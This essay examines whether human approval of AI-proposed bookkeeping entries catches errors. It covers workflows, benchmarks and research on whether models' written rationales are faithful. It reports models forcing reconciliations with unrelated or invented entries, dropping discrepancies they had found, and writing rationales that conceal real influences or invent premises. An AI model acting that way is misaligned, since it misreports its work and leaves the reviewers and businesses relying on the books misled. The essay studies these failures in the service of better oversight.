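# Does Approving an AI's Rationale Catch Its Errors in Financial Bookkeeping?

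## How AI entries reach the books through an approval step

Bookkeeping is the recording of what a business earns, spends, owns and owes. Each payment, invoice or transfer becomes an entry with an amount, a date and the accounts it affects. Together, the entries form the general ledger, which most people call the books and which businesses use for tax returns and loan applications. Many accounting programs now use AI to propose entries, each with a short written reason called the rationale. In the approval step, a person accepts, changes or rejects the proposed entry. In a small business, this may be the only time anyone looks at it.

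### The accounting behind an entry

Most businesses use double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in at least two accounts, with equal debits and credits. *Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by staff of the accounting-software company Digits, gives the example of a $44.80 Uber ride charged to a company credit card. The credit goes to the card account, because the company now owes the card issuer $44.80 more. The bookkeeper already knows this side of the entry because the charge arrived through the card's data feed, but still has to choose which account to debit, such as Travel or Meals. Debits equal credits whichever account the bookkeeper picks, so checking that the books balance cannot reveal a wrong choice.

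The options come from the chart of accounts, the business's own list of accounts for its entries. Among the more than 100 small businesses in the Digits benchmark, the lists ran from 15 to 281 categories, with a median of 66. *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks* (Dong, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2025) describes the same variety among users of QuickBooks, Intuit's accounting program for small businesses. Customers name their own categories, and two companies can file the same purchase under different ones. The right account for an Uber ride therefore depends on the company.

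Choosing the account for a line from the bank is called categorising, and the bookkeeper often has little information to use. Dong and colleagues note that Visa limits the merchant's name to 25 characters. QuickBooks receives about 6.2 billion transactions a year. Hapke and colleagues paid 12 accountants and final-year accounting students to categorise transactions by hand, and the participants took about 34 seconds per transaction. Some bank lines need to be matched to an existing record instead. If the business has already recorded a bill, the payment that later leaves the bank belongs with that bill, and categorising it separately would count the expense twice.

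Accruals are harder because they depend on timing. Under accrual accounting, a business records income when it earns it and expenses when it incurs them, regardless of when money moves. Puzzle's *AI Bookkeeping Agents* (2026), a software vendor's guide, gives the example of a company that sells a year's subscription for $12,000. If the customer pays in full on the first day, the bank feed shows a $12,000 deposit, but only $1,000 of it is income for that month. Someone who knows the contract has to set the schedule for recording the income.

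The bookkeeper closes the books at the end of each month. This involves reconciling them, which means comparing them with an outside record such as the bank statement and explaining the differences, then adding the accruals and fixing what looks wrong. In Digits, closing a month prevents later edits, imports and automations from changing it. A mistake found before the close takes a few clicks to fix, but afterwards someone has to reopen the month or post a correction in a later one. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that, among 79 small and midsize firms studied by Chloe Xie and Jung Ho Choi, those that embraced AI finished their monthly statements about two weeks after month-end, while the others took over a week longer.

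Accountants also try to have different people prepare and approve each entry. A second person may notice a mistake that the preparer missed, and someone who controls both steps can disguise a theft as an expense. *AccountAgent* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI accounting system whose access rights prevent any single role from both recording and approving a transaction. Having an AI prepare entries and a human approve them formally satisfies this rule, but it serves the rule's purpose only if the human forms their own judgement of the entry instead of accepting the software's.

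### One charge, from the bank to the books

Intuit's *Learn about updates to the new AI-powered banking page* describes how QuickBooks handles a card charge like the Uber one. The software downloads the charge from the card issuer and lists it under a Pending tab, which means it has cleared the bank but is not yet in the books. The software first looks for an existing record that matches the charge. If it finds none, it applies any rule the user has written for such charges, and otherwise proposes a category.

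The proposed category is based mainly on past transactions. According to Intuit's *How AI suggestions help match and categorize bank transactions*, QuickBooks uses the full bank description and the business's own history, so a company that has always filed Uber under Travel will get Travel again. If the business has no similar transactions, QuickBooks can use how other businesses categorize them. Confidence determines how the proposal appears. When one category stands out, QuickBooks fills it in as a "top suggestion". Weaker candidates don't appear in the table, and the user has to open the suggestion to see them.

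Hovering over an icon beside the category shows the rationale for the suggestion, which may include past transactions that the software found similar. The user can change the category, split the amount between several categories, or select Post, which moves the charge to the Posted tab and into the company's reports. The user can post the charge without opening the rationale.

Other products show the reason differently. Xero, a rival small-business program, labels each line with the method behind it. Xero's *The first pass, done. The final say, yours* lists the labels as "Match", "Rule", "Memory" (how this business treated similar lines) and "Prediction" (how other Xero users did). In Ramp, a company-card and expense platform, hovering over an icon reveals why the AI chose an account, and a yellow badge marks low confidence. Microsoft's Payables Agent, which works on supplier invoices inside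 the accounting system Business Central, automates the most. It takes the PDF from a mailbox, extracts the text, identifies the supplier and drafts the invoice line by line. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* explains that each field in need of review carries a tip with the agent's reasoning. The tips are meant to help users decide whether to adjust the draft and to help them trust the agent's work, two aims that conflict only when the draft is wrong.

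Digits' software proposes a category and a vendor or customer, scores its confidence in the proposal, and then either posts the entry or sends it to a person's checklist. Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026), a post whose author works with the invoice-coding company PredictAP, points out that "90% confident" should mean the software would be right in nine out of ten comparable cases. But invoices differ in many ways, and nobody has settled which ones count as comparable. A system whose 90% scores are right nine times in ten across all invoices can also still be badly overconfident about a particular one.

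The reviewer's decision also affects later entries. Digits applies every confirmation or correction to similar transactions from then on, so confirming a wrong entry can lead to more wrong entries. Puzzle warns that the software can go on miscategorising a vendor every month until somebody notices.

### One at a time, in bulk, or after the fact

These products ask for approval in three quite different ways, although vendors tend to describe all of them as keeping the human in control.

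The strictest arrangement requires a person to approve each entry individually. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* states that the agent creates only drafts and never posts an invoice without explicit human approval. It also tells users to review every draft, because the proposed accounts can be wrong. This arrangement may loosen, since Microsoft's preview documentation describes some steps in the process as compulsory for now but optional later.

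QuickBooks groups the transactions it is most confident about under "Ready to post" for bulk approval. According to Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features*, the user can review these transactions and then post them all with a single click. The user can also post them without reading any of the rationales.

With automatic posting, the software records everything above a confidence threshold and people review the rest. SAP, whose software runs the accounts of many large companies, uses two thresholds in a product that matches incoming payments to unpaid invoices. Proposals above the upper threshold clear automatically, and those between the two thresholds go to an accountant. The software hides proposals below the lower one, so the accountant has to match those payments without a suggestion. Ramp lets a business set a dollar limit for automatic treatment but not the confidence level.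 If the business also turns on automatic syncing, eligible card transactions that the AI has marked as ready go to the accounting system at midnight with no further human action.

Xero posts entries first and invites review afterwards. (Xero calls this "reconciling" a bank line, a looser use of the word than the comparison at month-end.) The software handles more than 60% of the lines it receives this way, and Xero's *What’s new in Auto Bank Reconciliation* (2026) reports that it had done so for over 100 million transactions by August 2026. The order matters because busy people may not review every entry, and an unreviewed line stays in Xero's books, whereas a pending QuickBooks entry stays out. The review can also be very quick. Xero quotes an accountant who did 300 transactions in about five minutes, or one second each, compared with 34 seconds each for categorising by hand in the Digits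 study. On another Xero page, the same quotation begins with "It" instead of "I", so the five minutes may be the time the software took, not the accountant.

Automatic posting relies on the confidence score to send doubtful entries to a person, and on that person to treat them as doubtful. MIT Sloan reports that accountants in Xie and Choi's study tended to follow the AI's suggestion even on uncertain transactions. Stanford Graduate School of Business, describing the same research, adds that senior accountants stepped in when confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept entries flagged as uncertain. An uncertain suggestion can still be right, so these findings do not show how many errors got through.

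### Counting what is left

Suppose a business has 2,000 entries a month and the AI gets 3% of them wrong, which makes 60 errors. The 3% is an illustration, but a realistic one. Digits reports that its own system was 97.8% accurate on 2,000 transactions from four businesses, which comes to 44 errors.

The catch rate is the share of wrong entries that the reviewer flags. The residual error rate is the share of all entries that are still wrong after approval. If a share p of entries is wrong and the reviewer catches a share d of those, and if every correction is right, then

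residual error rate = p(1 − d).

With an error rate (p) of 3% and a catch rate (d) of 50%, the residual error rate is 1.5%. The reviewer finds 30 of the 60 errors, and the other 30 enter the books with human approval. A catch rate of 90% would leave 6 errors, and a catch rate of 10% would leave 54.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which are correct entries that the reviewer flags as wrong. Even a careful reviewer will produce some because there are so many correct entries. If the reviewer wrongly flags 2% of the 1,940 correct entries, there will be about 39 false alarms beside 30 real catches, and most of the time spent on flagged entries will go to correct ones. If the reviewer also changes those 39 entries, the month will end with 69 errors, more than the AI made.

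Automatic posting changes the calculation again, because a reviewer can catch only the errors that the software sends for review. If s is the share of errors it sends, the residual error rate is p(1 − sd). Digits reports that 96.2% of transactions on its clients' books need no human involvement. At that rate, a person would see 76 of the 2,000 entries. Suppose the confidence score works well enough that half of the 60 errors are among those 76. A reviewer who catches half of those 30 errors would correct 15 and leave 45 on the books, and a perfect reviewer would still leave the 30 that were posted automatically.

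Xero advertises about 96% accuracy on the lines it posts automatically, which a footnote on its page defines as the percentage that users did not correct. An error that nobody noticed therefore counts as accurate. If all the corrections were justified, the remaining 4% is the error rate p multiplied by the catch rate d. The software could have got 4% of lines wrong with users catching every error, 8% with users catching half, or 16% with users catching a quarter. The share of lines still wrong would then be zero, 4% or 12%. Telling these cases apart requires a separate measurement of d.

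Some errors matter more than others. Suppose that 50 of the 60 errors are small purchases recorded in a similar but incorrect expense account, and the other 10 are serious enough to change the month's profit or the tax bill. A reviewer who finds 28 of the small errors and 2 of the serious ones has a catch rate of 50%, as in the example, but 8 of the 10 serious errors still reach the books. An approval step should therefore be judged by whether it lowers the residual error rate by a known amount for the errors that matter.

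## The errors AI systems make in bookkeeping

The approver's workload depends on how often the AI is wrong and what its errors look like. In published tests, the share of wrong entries ranges from about 2% to more than a quarter, largely because the tests cover different tasks. Some errors are visible as a mismatch between two numbers, but others leave the screen looking as it would if the entry were right.

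### What the reviewer sees

Comparing figures exposes a mechanical error. Suppose a supplier's invoice is for $1,480 and the AI records a bill for $1,840. If the program displays the invoice beside the draft, the reviewer can see both numbers. A reviewer who approves the bill anyway will probably discover the error later, because the business will pay $1,480 and the program will show $360 still owing. Charges from a bank feed rarely have this problem, since the software copies the amount instead of reading it off a document.

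A conceptual error misapplies an accounting rule. For example, a business pays $1,000 a month on a loan, $150 in interest and $850 to repay the debt, and the AI records the whole $1,000 as interest expense. The reviewer sees the lender's name, the right amount and an account called Interest Expense, which sounds like the right place for a loan payment. The reviewer can catch the error only if they know that repaying a debt isn't an expense.

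Knowing the rules doesn't help a reviewer catch a missing-fact error. Suppose the AI files a $260 restaurant charge under Meals, but the owner was celebrating a wedding anniversary, so the charge is a personal withdrawal. The screen shows a restaurant, the Meals account and perhaps the accurate rationale that restaurant charges usually belong there. Only someone who knows what the dinner was for can tell that the entry is wrong.

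An AI can also record an expense in the wrong period. For example, a $900 electricity bill for December arrives on 14 January, and the AI records it as a January expense. This makes December's profit $900 too high and January's $900 too low. The supplier, account and amount are correct, and the date on the screen matches the invoice date. The error is visible only from the dates of supply, which appear further down the invoice.

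When an AI omits an entry, the reviewer has nothing to approve or reject. For example, a supplier delivers $2,000 of goods in March and emails the invoice to an employee who has left. The AI never receives the invoice, so it proposes no entry. A reviewer who judged every proposed entry correctly would still miss this error, and a catch rate calculated from the proposed entries would not count it.

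The opposite error is recording the same bill twice. A supplier sends a $750 invoice and, three weeks later, a reminder with the same invoice attached, and the AI records both as bills. Each bill looks right by itself, so the reviewer has to remember the first one or search for it to notice the duplicate. This is a mechanical error because the invoice numbers match, but the two bills may be several screens apart.

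Some mistakes recur every month. For example, a company pays $89 a month for the servers that run its product, and the AI files the first charge under Office Supplies. Once someone approves it, the software uses the entry as a precedent for later charges. By the following year, the reviewer sees a familiar supplier, the usual amount and a suggestion that matches twelve earlier entries, all of them wrong. Those entries total only $1,068, but the same mistake can happen with a supplier that charges much more.

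The most troubling error is inventing an entry to make a reconciliation balance. For example, a bank statement shows $18,200, but the books show $18,650 because the software recorded a customer's $450 payment twice. Instead of finding the duplicate, the AI adds a $450 bank charge. The reviewer then sees matching balances and a small, plausible fee. The invented fee has no supporting document, but many real bank fees have none either, apart from the line on the statement. The reconciliation should have exposed the duplicate, but it now balances, even though expenses are $450 too high and the customer's account is still wrong.

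### A $12,000 machine booked as repairs

The following conceptual error is large enough to change a small company's results. On the first day of its financial year, a company buys a machine for $12,000. It expects to use the machine for five years, after which the machine will be worth nothing. The AI proposes this entry:

- debit Repairs and Maintenance, $12,000
- credit Cash, $12,000

The debit should go to an asset account such as Machinery, because the company still owns something useful after paying for it. The cost then becomes an expense gradually, through depreciation. The straight-line method spreads it evenly over five years, so each year's expense is $12,000 ÷ 5 = $2,400. The company records this at the end of each year by debiting Depreciation Expense and crediting Accumulated Depreciation, an account that reduces the machine's value on the balance sheet.

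Booking the machine as repairs records all $12,000 as an expense in the first year. Profit for that year is $12,000 − $2,400 = $9,600 too low. In each of the next four years, the company records no expense for the machine when it should record $2,400, so profit is $2,400 too high.

| Year | Expense recorded | Correct expense | Error in the year's profit | Asset value missing at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
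| 1 | $12,000 | $2,400 | $9,600 too low | $9,600 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 too high | $7,200 |
| 3 | $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 too high | $4,800 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 too high | $2,400 |
| 5 | $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 too high | $0 |

Over five years the errors cancel out, which is little comfort to an owner who applies for a loan after the first. If the correct profit for that year was $37,600, the bank would see $28,000, about a quarter less. (These are the figures in the company's accounts. Tax law may allow a faster deduction.)

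None of the routine checks finds the error. The cash balance is correct because $12,000 did leave the bank, so the bank reconciliation agrees to the cent. The trial balance, a list of every account's balance with debits in one column and credits in the other, still has equal totals because the wrong debit is the same size as the right one. The only unusual thing on the approval screen is the amount, which is large for a repair.

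The record determines whether the reviewer could have recognized the entry as wrong. If the invoice describes a new machine, the AI has misapplied a rule. If the only record is a bank line naming an engineering firm, the payment could equally be for a major repair, and the same wrong entry is a missing-fact error.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 overlooked a very similar error in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the expense platform Ramp and Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-written training material. A fictional law firm had paid $23,500 to contract attorneys on a case whose terms allowed it to recover the cost, so the payment belonged in an asset account. The firm had recorded it as an expense. The model had to check whether the firm had classified such costs correctly. It found zero balances in both the asset account and the supporting ledger,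 reported that the two agreed, and concluded that the general ledger needed no adjustment. The balances agreed because the $23,500 was missing from both. The model had also not opened the document that authorised the recovery.

### Accuracy on single entries

DualEntry, which sells accounting software, publishes one of the most up-to-date tests, *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026). The benchmark, whose version 1.0 dates from October, contains 101 invented tasks in eight areas, such as journal entries, supplier bills and month-end close. Each model works in the books of a test company, with tools for looking up accounts, suppliers and customers. A program then compares its answer with a fixed reference answer.

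Two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Argon, tied for first place with 92 of 101 tasks correct (91.1%). Three models got all 13 transaction-classification tasks right. In accounts receivable, which covers customers' invoices and payments, scores ranged from 4 to 11 tasks out of 12 (33.3% to 91.7%). Because these two areas have only 12 or 13 tasks each, one task changes a model's score by about eight percentage points.

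The pass rule is fairly lenient. Except on multiple-choice questions, an answer passes if it scores at least 0.8 out of 1, and a model passes a task if its answer passes in two of three runs. If a task gave equal weight to five details of an entry, an answer with one of them wrong would pass. DualEntry warns that a pass does not prove every detail correct.

The benchmark also measures consistency, the share of tasks that a model passes in all three runs. Gemini 4 Argon scored 86.1%. Grok 4.7 passed 88.1% of tasks under the two-out-of-three rule but only 74.3% in every run, so it failed exactly once on 14 tasks. A business normally runs the software once per transaction and uses the answer it gets. Grok's results imply that a single run passed between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time, depending on how many of its 12 failed tasks it passed once.

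Invented tasks are also tidier than real books. One classification task asks where to record a $450 payment to Staples, and the reference answer is Office Supplies. In a real company, the payment could be for a desk, or for printer paper that a client will reimburse. A reconciliation task gives the bank balance, the book balance and the $1,500 deposit that explains the difference, although finding that deposit is usually the hard part. Another 13 tasks are multiple-choice questions on accounting knowledge and don't involve recording an entry.

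Scores have risen quickly. DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* reported that none of 19 models exceeded 70% in an earlier round, and the best score in the later round covered by Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* was 77.3%. DualEntry cautions against combining results from different versions in one ranking, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The company also stands to gain from either outcome, because high scores show models doing well with its tools and low scores support its co-founder's argument to Accounting Today that AI needs the "system-level controls" that accounting software provides.

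Scores are lower on real bank transactions. In Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, the best general-purpose model chose the right account for 81% of 2,000 transactions. The system that Digits sells scored 97.8% on the same transactions. Extra tools and context raised the general-purpose model's score to 87%. At those rates, the general-purpose model would make 380 errors in 2,000 entries, or 260 with the extra tools and context, while Digits' system would make 44.

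Hapke and colleagues, who work for Digits, blame the general models' lower scores on missing business context, such as how a company recorded similar transactions in the past. If they are right, many of the errors are missing-fact errors. Digits' system had this context, so the comparison measures access to a company's history as well as the quality of the model. Scores also depend on which transactions are tested. In the January 2026 edition, Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.8% on the 2,000 transactions but 72.1% on the full set of 17,792. Digits' system scored 93.5% on the full set, which would mean 130 errors instead of 44 for a business with 2,000 monthly entries.

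Earlier models sometimes proposed accounts that were not in the company's chart of accounts, but this error has almost disappeared. At two of its settings, GPT-5.2 made it on none of the 17,792 transactions, yet at the higher of those settings it was right only 70.3% of the time. Software can automatically block an account that does not exist, but a wrong choice from the existing list looks valid.

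### Accuracy over a month or a year

Closing a set of books requires many entries that depend on one another. Each month's closing balances become the next month's opening balances, so an uncorrected error stays in the accounts.

In 2025, Penrose Labs, a New York team of AI researchers, tested models with AccountingBench, which required them to close a real software company's books month by month using a year of its financial data. *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (Public Accountant, 2025) reports that after the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a certified public accountant's. Errors compounded over the following months, leaving balances off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before fully interpreting the source data, and then had difficulty correcting the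 resulting errors.

Penrose also reported that when a reconciliation failed, models pulled in unrelated transactions to force a match. A reviewer who checked only whether the accounts agreed would have approved the result. According to Lee's *AI In Accounting*, a summary from an accounting firm, some models could not close the books for even one month. Models also had trouble with accruals, deferred revenue and depreciation, and tended to record income and expenses when cash moved instead, which produces wrong-period errors throughout the books.

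AccountingBench no longer shows what current models can do, but later tests have also found that long tasks are much harder than single entries. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a whole accounting period's paperwork for fictional companies, including invoices, contracts, bank statements and irrelevant documents. In 480 ordinary cases, the model had to write the entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce the closing balance sheet. The best model, GPT-5, got the balance sheet exactly right in 46% of these cases.

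Accounting software adds up the entries itself, so the balance sheet that a model's entries imply is more relevant to bookkeeping than the one the model writes. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on that measure, averaging 55%. The balance sheets that Gemini wrote were exactly right in 95% of the easiest cases and 2% of the hardest, which combined problems such as foreign currency, leases and deferred tax. Newer models than these six are now available.

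Tumpati and colleagues also counted Gemini's errors by kind, which few other tests do. Across the 480 cases, Gemini left out 1,033 entries, added 584 that did not belong, made 202 arithmetic errors and chose 85 wrong accounts. Omissions were the most common of these errors, and a reviewer of proposed entries cannot see them.

The scoring method probably makes wrong accounts look rarer than they were. It counts an account as wrong only when the amount and the cited documents are both right. If the citation is also wrong, the method counts the mistake as one missing entry and one extra entry. In a smaller sample, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount did not cite the right set of documents. A reviewer who followed those citations could find an unrelated invoice, or only part of the evidence, for an otherwise correct entry.

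*Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) also found omitted, repeated and invented transactions when an AI agent had to track who had paid for what in a conversation about shared expenses. Omissions were the most common error. One invented payment had the note "sandwich", a word that appears nowhere in the conversation.

Another *FinBalance* experiment is relevant to the forced reconciliations in AccountingBench. A program compared each balance sheet with the model's own entries, told the model where the two differed and gave it one chance to revise. For the three models reported, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But in some cases the documents contradicted each other, and the right response was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. After the same feedback, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate at identifying these contradictions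 fell by 52 percentage points, Qwen 3's by 17 and Gemini's by 13, though Gemini's drop could be due to chance. Tumpati and colleagues conclude that the feedback pushed models towards making the figures agree. Accounting software that asks an AI to keep trying until a difference reaches zero could have the same effect.

*APEX-Accounting* tested newer models on tasks that resemble a staff accountant's work at month-end. The 160 tasks are set at ten fictional companies, and solving one requires finding and reading seven or eight files on average. Experts broke each correct answer into yes-or-no criteria, about 14 per task. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of them. Benchek and colleagues ran every task eight times with each of nine models, and no model got more than 2.6% of tasks fully right all eight times. On 58% of tasks, no model produced a fully correct answer in any run.

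These figures understate how well the models would do on typical work. Mercor began with 599 candidate tasks, on which leading models scored consistently well, and kept the hardest groups so that the benchmark would distinguish between models. Low scores also make the benchmark more useful to Mercor, whose customers are trying to improve their models. Still, qualified accountants can do the remaining tasks, and a business cannot always tell in advance which of its month-end jobs will be hard.

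### The errors that remain in stronger models

Benchek and colleagues examined 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models. Reasoning failures made up 59% to 79% of each model's total, and none of the 74 came from misusing a tool. Typically the model found the right documents and often calculated the right intermediate figures, then applied the wrong basis or authority to them. In one case, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular purpose. The release required the donor's written authorisation, but the model accepted a report by the charity's program director instead. The amount was correct and the document was genuine, so a reviewer could have caught the error only by noticing that the wrong person wrote the document.

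Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes models that identify a discrepancy early in the task and then omit or contradict it in the final journal entry. Someone who sees only the final entry cannot tell that the model had the correct answer earlier.

Research on financial spreadsheets suggests that better models make fewer mechanical errors but not fewer errors of judgement. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) compared 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models with eight built on other models. Among the Claude and GPT agents' wrong attempts, 85% came from misreading the instructions or from poor professional judgement, and 13% from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the other agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. The Claude and GPT agents, which were stronger overall, made far fewer building errors but misread instructions and misjudged as often as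 the others. In one such mistake, an agent paid a full monthly salary twice a month.

Building a spreadsheet is different from keeping a ledger, so these percentages may not carry over to bookkeeping. If the pattern does carry over, reviewers will find fewer wrong digits as models improve, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones they can't catch by comparing two figures.

### How human bookkeepers compare

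People make many of the same errors. The 12 accountants and final-year students whom Digits paid to categorise transactions were right 79.1% of the time, a rate that would produce 418 errors in 2,000 entries. Digits now reports that five general-purpose models have beaten its human baseline.

However, the participants had only the information given to the models: the bank description, the amount, the account on the other side of the entry and the list of possible accounts. They could not consult past entries or ask anyone at the company. This makes the comparison with the models fair, but a bookkeeper who has worked for the same client for three years would know much more. Digits also sells software meant to take over this work, so it benefits from a low human score.

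Some of the human errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. Three people categorised each transaction, and on 10.4% of the transactions they gave three different answers. At most one of the three can match the reference answer, so those 208 transactions produced at least 416 wrong answers. If the 79.1% accuracy figure is an average over all 6,000 individual answers, that is about a third of the participants' errors. An AI that disagrees with the reference answer on such a transaction may likewise have made a choice that some accountants would defend.

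How AI compares with human accountants also depends on the model and the task. In the latest ranking on Digits' product page, which doesn't give scores, only GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash rank above the outsourced accountants, each only at some settings. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks below the accountants. In DualEntry's benchmark, by contrast, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 85.1% and GPT-6 Luna comes last at 66.3%. A business therefore can't assume that the model with the best score on one accounting test will make the fewest errors in its own books.

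On the longer *APEX-Accounting* tasks, people did much better than the models. Independent experts who had not seen the tasks solved 20 of them, and their answers differed from the reference answers on only 3 of 276 criteria, or 1.1%. The best model missed 43.6% of the criteria across the full benchmark. Mercor had selected tasks that were hard for AI, which widens the gap. It had the experts solve them to check its answer key, so the 1.1% describes careful experts working on problems with a single defensible answer. An ordinary bookkeeper with many clients and a deadline could have a much higher error rate.

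## What a written rationale can and cannot show

In an error like booking the machine as repairs, all the figures on the approval screen agree, so the reviewer has to judge the entry mainly by its rationale. The rationale helps only if rationales for wrong entries tend to be less convincing than those for right ones.

### How a model produces the text

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from the continuations it calculates are likely given the text so far. In a bookkeeping program, that text includes the invoice or bank line, the chart of accounts, perhaps some past entries, and whatever the model has already written. A rationale can therefore influence the choice of account only if the model writes it before naming the account, and even then it may have no effect.

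Models learn to explain from human explanations, so their rationales resemble what an accountant would write, but the model may have calculated the answer quite differently. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's Claude model added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is correct but isn't the method it used.

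Asking for a rationale can also change the answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports an experiment on housing choices in which asking models for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices. A vendor that adds rationales to its bookkeeping product may therefore change the entries, making them more or less accurate.

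Some reasons on an approval screen are more dependable because no model writes them. Software can attach a label such as Xero's "Rule" as it applies a rule, so the label records exactly what happened. The experiments below concern free text.

### Testing stated reasons against real causes

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. They can't read that process directly from a large model, so in most tests they change something and observe what happens to the answer and the explanation.

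In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues studied the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. They cut the reasoning short at different points and had the model answer from what remained. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. One possible explanation is that the model didn't need the reasoning for the easier questions, since it scored 96% on the easiest set with or without the reasoning.

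Other researchers plant a hint and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions to each of 12 models that anyone can download, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Classifying the same cases differently gave 82.6%, so the exact rate deserves little weight.

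Models acknowledged a hint least often, 35.5% of the time, when it told them they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Of all the hints, this one is most similar to how bookkeeping software relies on past entries. A rationale may therefore cite an accounting rule when the software has only repeated last month's choice.

Young also found that models mentioned hints much more often in their reasoning (about 87.5% of the time, by a rough keyword count) than in the final answer a user reads (about 28.6%). For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. A short rationale on an approval screen is more like the final answer. However, the models were asked to pick an option and weren't asked to list their influences, and people leave things out of short answers too. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning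 the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models without giving them hints. It used 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and then the reverse. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions and argued for it each time, in some cases citing different release dates for the same film. The share of pairs that showed this pattern consistently ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. The wording of a question may also affect which facts a model recalls, which would explain some of these cases. In bookkeeping, the equivalent would be a rationale that misdescribes an invoice to fit the chosen account.

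Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changed one fact at a time and compared each fact's effect on a model's answer with how often the model's explanations mentioned it. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time, and after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the candidate who was now the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender. An accounting team could run the same test by changing only the supplier's name on an invoice. If the account changes but the rationale still mentions only the goods, the rationale has left out something that affected the choice of account.

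Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained simple detectors to predict the answers of five small models from their internal activity before the models wrote any reasoning. Given one case that would end in "yes" and one that would end in "no", the detectors distinguished them correctly more than 90% of the time on most tasks. The detectors did worse on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most.

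*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in two larger models. On questions that mainly required recall, the models had often settled on an answer long before their text revealed it, but on harder science questions the written reasoning and the internal answer developed more closely together. Filing a familiar supplier's bill is more like recall, whereas working out a schedule for deferred revenue takes several steps. If the pattern carries over to bookkeeping, rationales reveal least about how the model reached the routine entries that make up most of a reviewer's list.

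The evidence closest to bookkeeping comes from *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), which studied models deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Accounting software makes a similar decision when it matches a payment to a bill. The models' own explanations were less faithful than explanations computed by separate methods after the decision.

### Three failures that need different remedies

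**The rationale doesn't reflect how the software chose the entry.** Suppose the software files an Uber charge under Travel because the last one went there, but writes that taxi fares are travel costs. The entry is right, so approving it does no harm. But if someone then orders lunch through Uber Eats, a reviewer who believed the stated reason would expect the software to choose Meals, when it would choose Travel again because of the earlier charges. People's stated reasons can be unreliable in the same way. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched.

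**The rationale reflects the choice but rests on a false premise.** For example, the software mistakes a supplier's quote for a bill, records a $3,400 expense and writes that the supplier has invoiced for completed work. It did make the entry for that reason, but anyone who opens the document can see that it is a quote. Models can also invent a premise to support an answer they were already likely to give. When Cox and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to push it towards a wrong answer, it wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In other cases the models stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow, which a careful reader can catch from the rationale alone.

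A rationale can state the right rule but omit a fact needed to apply it. For example, a company pays its landlord $3,000, and the software records it as rent, with the rationale that payments for office space are a rent expense. The rule is sound, but this payment is a refundable deposit, which belongs in an asset account. A reviewer could learn this from the lease or the person who signed it, but not from rereading the rationale.

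Better prose does not fix any of these failures. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), one way of prompting made models' explanations more like human ones but less faithful. A vendor that tunes its rationales until customers find them convincing could also make them less faithful.

### A good rationale for a bad entry

Here is the kind of rationale a model could write for the $12,000 machine, which the company should have recorded as an asset:

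> Halden Engineering charged $12,000 for work on the packing line. The invoice covers replacement parts for the existing machine. The company posted its last three payments to Halden to Repairs and Maintenance. Costs that keep equipment in its existing condition are an expense when incurred, so the full amount goes to Repairs and Maintenance.

It names the supplier, cites a precedent and states a real accounting rule. Suppose the reviewer checks each part:

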